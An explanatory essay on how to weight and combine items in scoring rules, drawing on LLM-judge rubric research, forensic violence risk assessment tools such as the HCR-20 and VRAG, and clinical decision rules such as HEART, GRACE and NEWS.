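A weighted sum lets strength on one item make up for failure on another, but some failures shouldn't be offset this way. In HealthBench's haemophilia case, an answer that mentions fluids and gives the right dose of clotting factor, but never directs the user to emergency help, scores 7 + 8 − 10 = 5 points. An answer that only gives the emergency instruction, and gives it in the third sentence, scores 0. The more dangerous answer scores higher, even though the rubric's largest weights are for emergency help.

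The deduction works as a veto within a sum only if it exceeds everything else the answer could earn, which here means more than 15 points. The prompt in *Eat Your Precision* similarly instructs the judge model to raise the weight of each item on what to avoid until violating that item loses at least as many points as the answer could gain from the items it guards.

A separate cut-off has the same effect more openly. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) scores AI output for finance from 0 to 5 on seven qualities. For high-stakes work, it recommends an average of at least 4.0 with no score below 3. An output with six scores of 5 and one of 0 would average 4.3 but still fail because of the 0.

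One wrong mark on a veto can reject a good answer. If a rule has five vetoes and the judge model wrongly triggers each one 3 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the rule will reject about 14 per cent of the answers that should pass.

### Rankings that survived reweighting

Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, tested three AI research agents on 70 management-consulting tasks. Each report went through about 15 yes-or-no checks, and a former consultant rated it from 0 to 3 on five qualities, such as data integrity and analytical rigour. The checks and the average rating each count for half of the total score. In the strict version, a zero on any of the five ratings makes the whole score zero. The researchers then tried four other sets of weights on the same reports.

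| Scoring | OpenAI's o3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half checks, half ratings, no veto | 61.5 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
| Half checks, half ratings, with veto | 61.4 | 52.6 | 38.5 |
| One quarter checks, three quarters ratings, with veto | 62.2 | 51.9 | 39.1 |
| Weights set by each part's correlation with acceptance, with veto | 60.8 | 51.3 | 38.5 |

The agents ranked in the same order every time. Some passages in the paper give the reverse order, but all the figures put o3 first. Changing the weights moved no agent's average by more than 1.3 points, whereas adding the veto lowered Claude's by 11.7, because 29 of its 70 reports had at least one zero.

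The flat maximum predicts this stability. The five ratings have an average correlation of 0.60 with each other, and no pair falls below 0.45. Hand's lower bound for them is 0.65, and the actual worst case, a score based on format alone, is 0.79. The checks and the average rating correlate 0.80. If they have a similar spread, changing their weights from equal to one quarter and three quarters gives a total that correlates about 0.99 with the original.

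The agents' average scores were also far apart, and each average covers 70 tasks, so changes on single tasks could cancel out. Using the same scores to count which agent did best on each task did change the order. Gemini came first with 26.3 wins, ahead of o3 with 24.8, with tied agents sharing the win.

Rankings change more easily when the scores are close. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) applied a Korean writing rubric that gives 40 points to content, 10 to organization and 50 to expression. Weighting the three equally swapped the ranks of two language models, Solar and Llama 3.1, but all four models' essays still outscored the students'. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) ranked 37 language models by how well they imitate survey respondents, using a score with five parts. Equal weights gave nearly the same ranking as the chosen weights, with a rank correlation of 0.99, but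 weights that favoured the parts on correlation and reliability lowered it to 0.50. A ranking that stays the same under equal weights can therefore still change when the weights concentrate on a few parts.

### Fixed and generated weights for agent safety

In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train AI agents, which act through tools such as web search and file systems, to behave more safely. The rubrics cover the choice of tools, the inputs the agent gives them, the final response, and helpfulness. One version used fixed weights for these four parts. In the other, a language model generated new weights for each task. They tested the weights by training models with them, so their results reflect the effects of training as well as how the rubric ranks answers.

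Tailoring the weights to the task brought no benefit. Across three models, the fixed weights scored 0.1 to 3.0 points better on safety, and the difference in useful tool use ranged from −1.0 to +0.8 points. However, the fixed weights were unequal, and the researchers had chosen them with the help of these experiments.

Removing a part altogether had larger effects. Without the part on the final response, the safety score fell by 12.0 points, and without the part on tool choice it fell by 5.7. Removing the part on tool inputs raised safety by 6.2 points and cut useful tool use by 3.8, which suggests that this part had increased useful tool use at the expense of safety. Gunjal and colleagues also found little difference between models trained with and without rubric weights, but rubrics with a broad range of items did better than those limited to the essentials.

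### When equal weights pick the worse answer

The best case for careful weighting comes from comparisons of two answers. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. One answer correctly says Paris. The other is wrong but has a heading and a friendly closing line. If the rubric has one equally weighted item for each of these three features, the wrong answer wins by two items to one. The right answer wins only if correctness counts for more than twice as much as each of the other items. In another of the paper's examples, three overlapping items reward the same recommendation, and an answer that makes it beats a more informative one.

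Their remedy replaces numerical weights with comparisons. A language model sees two items at a time and picks the one that matters more for the question, or neither. It compares each pair twice, once in each order, and a preference counts only if both answers agree. The method then treats the more important item as worth a fixed multiple of the other and computes the set of weights that best fits all the comparisons. If the comparisons are too inconsistent, the model repeats them once after seeing its earlier reasons.

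Yang and colleagues tested this on six sets of answer pairs with preference labels, using the same items and marks for every method. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher, with ties counting as half.

| Preference data | Equal weights | Model assigns the weights directly | Weights from pairwise comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 79.5 |
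| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 72.3 | 76.2 |

The pairwise weights scored 1.3 to 4.2 points higher than equal weights. The weights the model was asked to write down scored less than a point higher where they helped, and did worse than equal weights on two of the six sets. Most rubrics with unequal weights get them in roughly this second way.

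The gains are modest, and the researchers chose two of the method's settings separately for each data set, which favours it. A method that only lowered the weight of overlapping items, regardless of their importance, gained 1.7 points on average, compared with 2.6 for the pairwise weights. Much of the error from equal weights may therefore come from double counting. The choice of judge model also mattered at least as much as the weights. With equal weights, accuracy on the RM-Bench chat pairs ranged from 66.8 to 74.0 per cent across five judge models, while the pairwise weights added between 0.3 and 2.9 points.

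Results were also stable for any multiple of 2 or more. The weights had to reflect which items were more important but not by how much, so the study shows a flat maximum even though it argues against equal weights.

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) objects to equal weights because they ignore how reliably judge models mark each item. Giving less weight to hard-to-judge items such as tone would reduce noise. But weighting by reliability alone would shift points towards the items that are easiest to check, and in the Paris example the heading is as easy to check as the answer.

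The accuracy figures for the pairwise weights all measure agreement with recorded preferences, so they show which weights match people's or models' tastes. Yang and colleagues warn that in fields such as healthcare the weighting model may be unable to identify which items matter, and suggest that experts supply some of the comparisons. For a HealthBench conversation with the median 11 items, comparing every pair would take 55 comparisons.

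## Total score or professional rating in violence risk assessment

Forensic psychiatry, unlike the research on rubric weights, can test its rules against outcomes, because criminal records show which patients reoffended after leaving a secure hospital. Clinicians have used both kinds of rule on the same question since the 1990s. A wrong answer can mean keeping a patient in hospital longer than necessary, or releasing someone who then attacks another person. *A Clinical Feasibility Study of the Forensic Psychiatry and Violence Oxford (FoVOx)* puts violent reoffending after discharge at 2 to 8 per cent a year in high-income countries.

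### One instrument of each kind

Skeem and Monahan (2011), in *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment*, divide risk assessment into four steps: choosing the risk factors, measuring them, combining them and estimating the risk. A clinician working without a tool does all four by judgment.

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) fixes all four in advance. Its developers chose the items and set their points according to how they related to violent reoffending in records of past offenders whose later behaviour was known. For example, suppose that 30 per cent of all the past offenders reoffended, but 45 per cent of those with a certain feature did and only 20 per cent of those without it. A rule that adds one point for every five percentage points above the average, and subtracts one for every five below, would give three points for having the feature and minus two for not having it.

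An assessor scores a new patient on the same items, adds up the points and looks up the total in a table that shows how many earlier people with similar totals reoffended within a set period. As *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* explains, some items may still need clinical judgment, but fixed rules combine them, and nobody has to explain why an item predicts violence. Psychologists call these tools actuarial.

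The Historical Clinical Risk Management-20 (HCR-20) specifies only which items to assess and how to score them. Its developers took the 20 items from the research literature and the advice of clinicians. Ten cover the patient's history, five the patient's recent condition, and five circumstances that could affect future risk. The assessor scores each item 0 if absent, 1 if possibly or partly present, and 2 if present.

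The remaining steps rely on judgment. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* (Acklin and Velasquez, 2021) describes a procedure in which the assessor considers how relevant each item is to the patient, works out what might lead the patient to be violent, plans how to manage the risk, and then gives a summary judgment. For the HCR-20, that judgment is a rating of low, moderate or high. The tool has no cut-offs, so two patients with the same item scores can receive different ratings.

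This method is called structured professional judgment, and in one survey 90 per cent of medium-secure units in the UK reported using it. Researchers often add up the HCR-20 scores anyway, which gives a total from 0 to 40. One assessment can therefore produce two predictions, the total and the professional rating, and it is not always clear which one a published accuracy figure describes.

### Fitted points against a plain sum

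*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 10,460 patients discharged from forensic hospitals in 12 countries. Its main analysis included only independent tests on at least 100 patients. The table gives the pooled results for violent reoffending.

| Tool | Studies | Pooled AUC | 95 per cent interval | Range across studies |
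|---|---|---|---|---|
| H10 (the ten historical items of the HCR-20) | 3 | 0.72 | 0.65 to 0.79 | 0.61 to 0.76 |
| HCR-20, version 2 | 9 | 0.69 | 0.65 to 0.72 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| VRAG | 4 | 0.69 | 0.63 to 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.74 |
| Static-99, an actuarial tool for sexual reoffending | 4 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.73 | 0.54 to 0.69 |

The HCR-20 and the VRAG had the same AUC, so the HCR-20's items, which were not fitted to a set of cases, ranked patients about as well as the VRAG's, which were. But the interval around the VRAG's AUC allows a difference of about 0.06 in either direction, and the two AUCs come from different sets of studies.

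The article gives one figure for the HCR-20 without separating total scores from final ratings. The H10 has no final rating, so its 0.72 almost certainly describes a total score. The ten clinical and risk management items added nothing detectable to the ten historical ones. Some services already use the historical items as a screening test. According to *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women*, prison clinicians in Victoria, Australia, score them from a woman's file and carry out the full assessment only if she scores at least 8 out of 20.

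Shrinkage, the loss of accuracy when a model is applied to new samples, helps explain why the fitted tool has no advantage. *Do Structured Risk Assessments Predict Violent, Any, and Sexual Offending* (Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1994 reanalysis by Mossman in which statistical models had an AUC of 0.89 in the samples used to build them and 0.71 in new ones.

Two larger reviews covered a wider range of people. *The efficacy of violence prediction* (Yang, Wong and Coid, 2010) compared nine tools because earlier comparisons had produced inconsistent results. Viljoen and colleagues list it among the reviews that found moderate accuracy. On the scale they use, an AUC of 0.64 is medium and 0.71 is large. Singh, Grann and Fazel's 2011 review covered 68 studies and 25,980 people. According to Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured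 Professional Judgment*, the review found that actuarial and structured judgment tools predicted violence about equally well.

Comparisons between whole tools cannot isolate the effect of fitted weights, because the tools also differ in their items. A cleaner test would apply fitted and equal weights to the same HCR-20 scores and try both on new patients.

### The plain sum against the final rating

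Guy's 2008 doctoral dissertation, *Performance Indicators of the Structured Professional Judgment Approach for Assessing Risk*, surveyed 113 studies. According to Palo Alto University's summary, structured judgment tools did about as well as actuarial ones, particularly when researchers used the final ratings instead of summed item scores.

Studies that compared the total score with the professional rating for the same people tend slightly toward the opposite result. Several used the ERASOR, a 25-item structured judgment tool for estimating whether a teenager who has committed a sexual offence will commit another. *Assessing Youth Who Sexually Offended* (Chu, Ng and colleagues, 2012) quotes these AUCs from earlier work.

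| Study and outcome | Sum of items | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| Validation study, repeat sexual assault | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Rajlic and Gretton, sexual reoffending | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Rajlic and Gretton, other reoffending | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Study of 193 youths, sexual reoffending | Not significant | 0.64, just short of significance |

The total score may have a higher AUC than the professional rating largely because the rating has only three levels. Many people get the same rating of low, moderate or high, and the AUC counts each tied pair as half right. If scores follow bell curves, sorting a total with an AUC of 0.72 into three groups of similar size lowers the AUC to about 0.68, even though the underlying judgment is the same. This drop would account for most of the gap in the table.

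Chu and colleagues tested the ERASOR on 104 young men in Singapore. Both the total score and the professional rating predicted sexual reoffending, but only the rating predicted how soon it happened. This is slight evidence for the rating, because only about 12 of the men reoffended if their rate matched the 11.5 per cent found in another Singaporean sample. Three psychologists also scored 16 of the files separately, and their agreement was only fair on both the total (0.49) and the rating (0.43), where 1 is perfect. Adding up the item scores by rule improved agreement little, probably because the psychologists already differed on the items.

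A total score also needs a rule for missing information, whereas an assessor giving a rating can weigh it case by case. Chu and colleagues scored an unknown item 0 and an absent one 1, so an unknown risk factor added less to the total than one that had been ruled out. Laake, Roaldset and colleagues (2026), in *"Don't know" scores should be considered when assessing violence risk for youth*, found signs that an unknown item indicates more risk than an absent one. They followed 517 young people in psychiatric units and care homes, 59 of whom were violent or made threats during their stay. On 11 of 12 items, violence was more common among those marked "don't know" than among those marked "no". The difference was statistically significant only for lack of empathy after adjusting for sex and type of institution.

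Many studies cannot compare the total score with the professional rating. *Predicting Reoffending Using the Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth (SAVRY)*, a study of young offenders in Hunan, had no final ratings to test because clinicians there did not usually record them. Some of the evidence for structured professional judgment therefore supports adding up items that were not fitted to outcome data.

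### Tools against unstructured judgment

Viljoen and colleagues describe a Texas death penalty case, *Coble v. Texas*, in which a psychiatrist who had not met the defendant for 18 years judged him dangerous without using any tool. The American Psychological Association told the Supreme Court that such judgments were unreliable, but in 2011 the court declined to hear the case.

Most psychologists share the association's view, but for a long time the evidence behind it was poor. Viljoen and colleagues (2021) examined nine earlier reviews, including Guy's, and found that none had directly compared risk assessment tools with unstructured judgment. The reviews drew on 46 usable studies of unstructured judgment, with 11,174 participants, and 89 per cent of those studies had a high risk of bias. Only about a third of the studies measured an explicit judgment of risk. In 41 per cent, researchers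 inferred one from a legal decision, for example by assuming that a released prisoner had been judged safe, although judges also consider factors such as blame and jail space.

Better evidence comes from *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025), which pooled 31 studies that directly compared the two, with 169 effect sizes from 45,673 judgments. Total scores on the tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than unstructured judgments did, and the advantage remained after accounting for risk of bias. This strongly supports adding up the items, but it does not show that final ratings have the same advantage.

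Whether people predict as well as risk tools can also depend on how the comparison is run. In 2018, Dressel and Farid found that untrained people recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Participants learned whether each prediction was right before making the next one, which practising clinicians rarely do. In 2020, Lin and colleagues withheld that feedback, and the tools did significantly better than the people.

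### What similar AUCs can hide

Two tools that count many of the same facts will rank people similarly whatever their weights, so when such tools perform about equally well, the overlap is part of the reason. The H10 is half of the HCR-20, and guidelines advise assessors to score the HCR-20's psychopathy item only from the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R). The PCL-R is one of the most studied tools in Ogonah and colleagues' review, with 13 studies.

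Small samples can also produce apparent ties or apparent differences. Of the 50 studies in Ogonah and colleagues' review, 19 had fewer than 100 patients, and *Risk Tools Predict Recidivism for Men With Low Intellectual Ability* notes that single studies in its field typically include fewer than 20 reoffenders. By Hanley and McNeil's standard formula, a tool with a true AUC of 0.70, tested on 100 patients of whom 15 reoffend, will usually score between 0.54 and 0.86. Across the review's 46 studies of violent reoffending, AUCs ranged from 0.39 to 0.86.

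Developers often test their own tools. Palo Alto University's summary cites a 2013 analysis by Singh, Grann and Fazel in which studies by a tool's designers reported about twice the predictive validity that independent studies did. None of the 25 studies with a designer among the authors disclosed a conflict of interest. Ogonah and colleagues avoided this problem in their main analysis by using only independent tests, but they still rated 49 of their 50 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of weak statistical analysis.

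When treatment prevents violence, a good prediction looks wrong. Suppose a tool puts 100 patients in a high-risk group and 100 in a low-risk group, and that without help 40 of the first group and 10 of the second would be violent. The AUC is 0.70. If staff prevent half of the violence in the high-risk group, the AUC falls to 0.60, although the tool has served its purpose. In the studies that Viljoen and colleagues examined in 2021, 84 per cent of the unstructured judgments came from real practice, where staff could act on them, while researchers made all the structured ones only for research. Those comparisons were therefore biased towards the tools. For the same reason, comparing a final rating that staff act on with a total score that a researcher calculates later favours the total score.

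The AUC also does not measure calibration, which only one of Ogonah and colleagues' 50 studies reported. *Discrimination and Calibration Properties of the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide–Revised* (Wirove, Olver and Haag, 2022) tested the VRAG's successor on people in Alberta found not criminally responsible because of mental disorder. The instrument ranked them well but substantially overestimated how many would be violent.

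In 47 of the 50 studies, the outcome was a new offence or a similar official record, so it included only what the authorities recorded. Viljoen and colleagues point out that police watch Black and Indigenous people more closely, which inflates their arrest rates. A tool fitted to arrests can add points for that extra attention, and those points will look accurate when the tool is tested against arrests.

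### The dispute over the final rating

Defenders of the final rating think prediction is the wrong goal. *Formulation of Violence Risk Using Evidence-Based Assessments*, a chapter from the group of Stephen Hart, a leading developer of structured professional judgment, welcomes a move away from "numbers-based actuarial thinking." A hospital needs to know what might make a patient violent and what staff could do about it, which a total score does not show. *Evaluation of a Model of Violence Risk Assessment Among Forensic Psychiatric Patients*, a 2003 study, lists other complaints about strict formulas: they may not work outside the sample that produced them, they can leave out important risk factors, and they respond poorly to change. A rating can also take account of a rare fact, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example.

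Critics reply that the assessor scores 20 items carefully but then combines them informally into a rating, which brings back the inconsistency that lens model studies found and that the tool was supposed to remove. In 1998, Quinsey and colleagues argued that actuarial methods were better than clinical judgment and should replace it completely, because mixing the two would contaminate the actuarial method.

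The critics' strongest evidence is a meta-analysis by Hanson and Morton-Bourgon of 118 studies and more than 45,000 sexual offenders. As *Developmental and Psychological Profiles, Risk Assessment, and Recidivism* reports, actuarial tools were the most accurate, followed by structured professional judgment and then unstructured judgment. When clinicians adjusted an actuarial score, the prediction usually got worse. But Hanson and Morton-Bourgon noted that few studies had directly compared actuarial tools with structured professional judgment. Changing a finished score also differs somewhat from forming a rating from scored items.

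Neither the total score nor the professional rating has shown a clear advantage in accuracy. This weakens the critics' claim that the rating does real damage, but it also means that the defenders' case depends on the rating process leading to better care. Viljoen and colleagues say that some studies have found better treatment planning and less violence after hospitals adopted assessment tools, but that the results are scarce and variable. For a different forensic question, whether a defendant was criminally responsible, Acklin and Velasquez suggest keeping the structured list but also combining the evidence formally. Hospitals could do something similar by recording both the sum and the rating, then following up the patients on whom the two disagree.

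### Expert lists with no violence on record

The HCR-20 is much like an expert-written rubric, because experts chose its items and researchers weight them equally when adding them up. Its AUC of 0.69 is well above chance, but when a person who became violent is paired with one who did not, the nonviolent person still scores higher nearly a third of the time. The HCR-20's developers had an advantage over most rubric writers, because they could read research that had followed people to see who became violent.

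Tools for assessing the risk of violent extremism use the same approach where outcome data are missing. Hassan, Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues (2022) explain in *Are tools that assess risk of violent radicalization fit for purpose* that attacks are rare and that research on attackers often lacks a comparison group. All the tools that practitioners used were structured judgment tools. Hassan and colleagues cite an earlier review that found no support for one widely used tool, the VERA-2R, beyond the plausibility of its content and agreement between raters. HealthBench's items have much the same support.

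*Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* found that only one such tool, the TRAP-18, had been tested even roughly against actual events. The test was retrospective and relied on public information. In one study, nine items differed significantly in frequency between people who had carried out attacks and people who had not. Seven were more common among the attackers, as the tool's scoring implies, but two were more common among the non-attackers. Raters could agree perfectly on those two items and still count them in the wrong direction.

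## Consensus and data in clinical decision rules

Emergency and intensive care doctors usually know within days or weeks whether a patient had a heart attack or died, while forensic hospitals may wait years to learn whether a former patient has become violent. Researchers have therefore tested clinical decision rules, which help doctors decide whom to X-ray, admit or watch closely, on thousands and sometimes millions of patients.

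### Deriving a rule from data

The Ottawa ankle rules help doctors decide whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray. Doctors in emergency departments X-ray almost all ankle injuries, but only about 15 per cent involve a significant fracture. Under the rules, a person with pain around the ankle bones needs an X-ray only if pressing on particular parts of those bones hurts or the person cannot take four steps. A similar rule covers the middle of the foot.

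To derive a rule of this kind, researchers first list candidate findings, such as age, swelling, tender spots and the ability to walk. Doctors record all of them for every patient before anyone sees the X-ray. The researchers then record the outcome, in this case whether the patient has a fracture, for everyone, including those a doctor would have sent home. A statistical procedure selects the findings that together separate the patients with fractures from the rest.

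The next step is to weight the findings. The Ottawa rules need no points, because any one of the findings is enough to order an X-ray. Other rules turn statistical weights into whole numbers that a nurse can add up. Badriyah, Briggs and colleagues did this in *Decision-tree early warning score (DTEWS) validates the design* for hospital patients whose condition might suddenly get worse. Their program divided each vital sign, such as pulse or breathing rate, into ranges and calculated how often death followed within 24 hours of a reading in each range. The average was about 1 per cent. A range with below-average risk got 0 points, a range with up to twice the average got 1, up to three times 2, and anything higher 3.

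No deaths in the data followed readings below 32.1 °C, so dangerously cold patients would have scored 0 for temperature, while those just below 36 °C would have scored 2 or 3. Badriyah and colleagues overrode the program's scores and gave the coldest patients 3 points.

Finally, researchers test the finished rule on new patients. They usually report its sensitivity, the share of people with the outcome whom the rule flags, and its specificity, the share of people without the outcome whom it clears. Yazdani, Jahandideh and Ghofrani (2006), in *Validation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Iran*, tested the rules on 200 patients. The rules flagged all 37 fractures, a sensitivity of 100 per cent. They cleared 66 of the 163 patients without a fracture, a specificity of 40.5 per cent, and those 66 could have skipped the X-ray. The true sensitivity could be lower than 100 per cent, because a rule that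 missed one fracture in twelve would still catch all 37 about one time in 25.

### Making a rule by consensus

A panel can replace the statistical steps with discussion. Its members propose items and agree on points and thresholds, often by the Delphi method, which Grove and Meehl suggested to clinics. One example is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which intensive care doctors use to score how badly a patient's organs are failing. According to *The SOFA score*, the score followed a consensus meeting in 1994 and gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points. Its developers meant it to describe illness rather than predict death.

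A small group of clinicians can also write a rule from their own sense of what matters. In *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain*, Backus, Six and colleagues (2011), some of whom had created the HEART score, describe it as based on expert opinion instead of regression. It gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five items: history, the electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), age, risk factors, and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood.

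Many well-known rules mix the two approaches.

| Rule | Choice of items | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| HEART, for chest pain | Clinicians' judgment | 0, 1 or 2 points for each item, by judgment |
| TIMI, for unstable angina (heart pain that can lead to a heart attack) and heart attacks that are less obvious on the ECG | Regression on 1,957 patients kept seven of twelve candidates | 1 point for each item |
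| GRACE, for the same conditions as TIMI and also heart attacks that are obvious on the ECG | Regression on 11,389 patients found eight independent risk factors | Fitted, then converted to points, up to 372 in total |
| NEWS, for patients on hospital wards | Vital signs that nurses already record | Researchers tuned an earlier score by hand to predict deaths, and a panel edited it slightly |
| DTEWS, for the same patients as NEWS | The same vital signs as NEWS | Calculated from death rates, with one correction by judgment |

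NEWS, the National Early Warning Score, is the easiest to misclassify. In *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020) found 34 papers that had developed such scores. They classed 29 as statistical, two as modifications of existing scores, and three, including NEWS, as based on clinical consensus. But the Royal College of Physicians group behind NEWS had made only minor changes to an earlier score, ViEWS, whose creators had repeatedly adjusted its ranges to predict death within 24 hours. Gerry and colleagues class ViEWS as statistical.

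### HEART against TIMI and GRACE

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation and comparison of six GRACE models*, compared the chest-pain scores on 2,886 patients at two Chinese hospitals. Within 30 days, 590 of them had a major cardiac event, usually the heart attack that had brought them in. GRACE has six formulas, each fitted to a different outcome. The last column gives the share of events that each score flagged at a cut-off that correctly cleared at least 95 per cent of the patients who had no event.

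| Score | AUC | 95 per cent interval | Events flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE, death or heart attack in hospital | 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.84 | 43.7 |
| HEART | 0.82 | 0.80 to 0.83 | 32.5 |
| GRACE, death or heart attack from admission to six months | 0.82 | 0.81 to 0.83 | 38.6 |
| GRACE, death in hospital | 0.75 | 0.73 to 0.76 | 23.4 |
| GRACE, death from admission to six months | 0.73 | 0.72 to 0.75 | 20.3 |
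| GRACE, death in the six months after discharge | 0.72 | 0.70 to 0.73 | 19.8 |
| TIMI | 0.71 | 0.69 to 0.73 | 20.2 |
| GRACE, death or heart attack in the six months after discharge | 0.70 | 0.68 to 0.71 | 15.4 |

HEART clearly beat TIMI and four of the GRACE formulas, and it matched the other two GRACE formulas on AUC. But HEART had an advantage because it was designed for everyone who arrives with chest pain. TIMI and GRACE were developed from patients with already confirmed heart disease, to predict how those patients would fare. A rule based on expert opinion can beat a fitted rule that is used on patients or outcomes it was not fitted to.

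One GRACE formula predicts death in hospital, and another predicts death or heart attack in hospital. Both use the same eight items but weight them differently. The second had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.75 for the first, a much larger gap than the flat maximum would suggest. Zheng and colleagues think the second did better because it was fitted to heart attacks as well as deaths. Earlier studies that found HEART better than GRACE had tested only the formula for death in hospital.

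Troponin accounts for much of the accuracy. The first troponin test was positive in 370 of the 590 patients who had an event and 119 of the 2,296 who did not. Used alone as a yes-or-no rule, it would have had an AUC of 0.79, higher than the AUCs of TIMI and four of the GRACE formulas. This result is partly circular, because doctors diagnose a heart attack from a rise or fall in substances such as troponin.

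Two other results probably overstate HEART's accuracy. Backus and colleagues report an AUC of 0.90 among 880 patients and call HEART superior to the older scores, but the AUCs they compare come from different studies with different outcomes, and they acknowledge that a direct comparison is desirable. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of CPS, HEART and TIMI Score*, the AUCs were 0.98 for HEART and 0.94 for TIMI, but only 26 of the 102 patients had an event.

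### Early warning scores

Badriyah and colleagues compared their program's score with NEWS on 198,755 sets of vital signs from 35,585 hospital admissions. The outcome was cardiac arrest, an unplanned move to intensive care, or death within 24 hours. The AUC was 0.877 for the program's score and 0.873 for NEWS. The two scores assigned similar points and differed mainly for slow breathing and high blood pressure, which were rare in the data.

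The close match is weak evidence for consensus. Researchers had used the same database to tune ViEWS, so both scores were in effect fitted to these patients. Some of the team had also created ViEWS, and some had a financial interest in the software that collected the data.

In a larger test, *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared three points-based scores with three commercial AI models on 362,926 stays at seven American hospital sites. In 16,693 of these stays, the patient went from a ward to intensive care or died on a ward.

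| Score | Type | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| eCART | AI model | 0.895 |
| NEWS2, a revision of NEWS | Points | 0.831 |
| NEWS | Points | 0.829 |
| Rothman Index | AI model | 0.828 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | AI model | 0.808 |
| MEWS, an older score | Points | 0.757 |

NEWS, which a nurse can calculate on paper, matched one AI model and beat another. But eCART did much better than NEWS, so a good rule fitted to enough data can improve on hand-set points. At cut-offs where each caught about half of the readings that came before a deterioration, 17.3 per cent of eCART's alerts were correct, compared with 9.5 per cent of NEWS's. Over whole hospital stays, eCART would have raised an alert for 41,540 fewer patients than NEWS but caught 66 fewer deteriorations. Churpek led work on an earlier version of eCART, so an independent test would be valuable.

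### APACHE II and its successors

Moreno and Nassar (2017), in *Is APACHE II a useful tool for clinical research?*, call the Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation II, published in 1985, the most widely used prognostic index in intensive care. It also combines judgment with data. Clinicians set its points largely by judgment, but the equation that converts a patient's total into a probability of dying was fitted to recorded deaths. Its successors rely more on statistical fitting.

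The direct comparisons favour the newer models, though usually by little. *Outcomes following oesophagectomy in patients with oesophageal cancer* used a British intensive care database to test three models on 5,767 admissions after surgery to remove the oesophagus. Some of these patients were in the data used to develop one of the models, ICNARC. Without them, the AUC was 0.65 for ICNARC, 0.63 for another fitted model, SAPS II, and 0.60 for APACHE II. The intervals overlap, and none of the models ranked these patients well.

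*Feasibility of transitioning from APACHE II to SAPS III as prognostic model* found that APACHE II and the newer SAPS 3 both performed well in a Brazilian intensive care unit, though SAPS 3 sometimes did better. *Performance of Three Prognostic Models in Patients with Cancer* found that APACHE II, APACHE IV and SAPS 3 all ranked cancer patients in China very well by risk of death, but SAPS 3's predictions came closest to the actual number of deaths.

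### Ranking patients and stating their risk

HEART ranked the Chinese patients well, but the risks its designers had published did not fit them. Backus and colleagues give event rates from the study of 880 patients: 0.9 per cent for low scores, 12 per cent for middle scores and 65 per cent for high scores. The table applies these rates to Zheng and colleagues' patients. The observed numbers are calculated from their published sensitivities and predictive values.

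| HEART score | Patients | Predicted rate | Predicted events | Observed events | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 639 | 0.9% | 6 | 19 | 3.0% |
| 4 to 6 | about 1,607 | 12% | 193 | 229 | 14% |
| 7 to 10 | about 640 | 65% | 416 | 342 | 53% |

The predicted total of 615 events was close to the 590 observed because the errors partly cancel, but low-scoring patients had more than three times the predicted risk. Some of that gap may come from the study designs, since the two studies defined events slightly differently and Zheng and colleagues left out patients whose ECG showed the most obvious type of heart attack. Even so, a doctor who relied on the published rate would have underestimated the risk for low-scoring patients.

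To recalibrate the score, a hospital could replace the predicted rates with its own observed ones. The AUC would stay the same. For a rule that gives each patient a probability, analysts often use

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

where the odds are the probability of the event divided by the probability that it does not happen. If b is positive, the formula preserves the ranking. For example, if b is 1 and a halves the odds, a 50 per cent risk becomes 33 per cent and a 20 per cent risk becomes 11 per cent. Estimating a and b needs recorded outcomes, but far fewer than estimating a separate weight for every item.

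*Performance of critical care prognostic scoring systems in low and middle-income countries*, a systematic review, includes a 2011 study in which Khwannimit and Bhurayanontachai recalibrated APACHE II. The AUC was 0.936 both before and after. A common measure of the mismatch between predicted and observed deaths fell from 104.2 to 16.1, low enough that chance could explain the remaining mismatch.

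In Zheng and colleagues' study, the GRACE formula with the highest AUC was the only one of the six to fail the calibration test.

### Setting a cut-off

If the costs of both kinds of error are known, calibrated probabilities are enough to set a cut-off. Let p be a patient's probability of a cardiac event, M the cost of sending home someone who then has one, and F the cost of admitting someone who does not. Sending the patient home has an expected cost of p × M, and admitting them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Admission is therefore the better choice when

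p > F ÷ (F + M)

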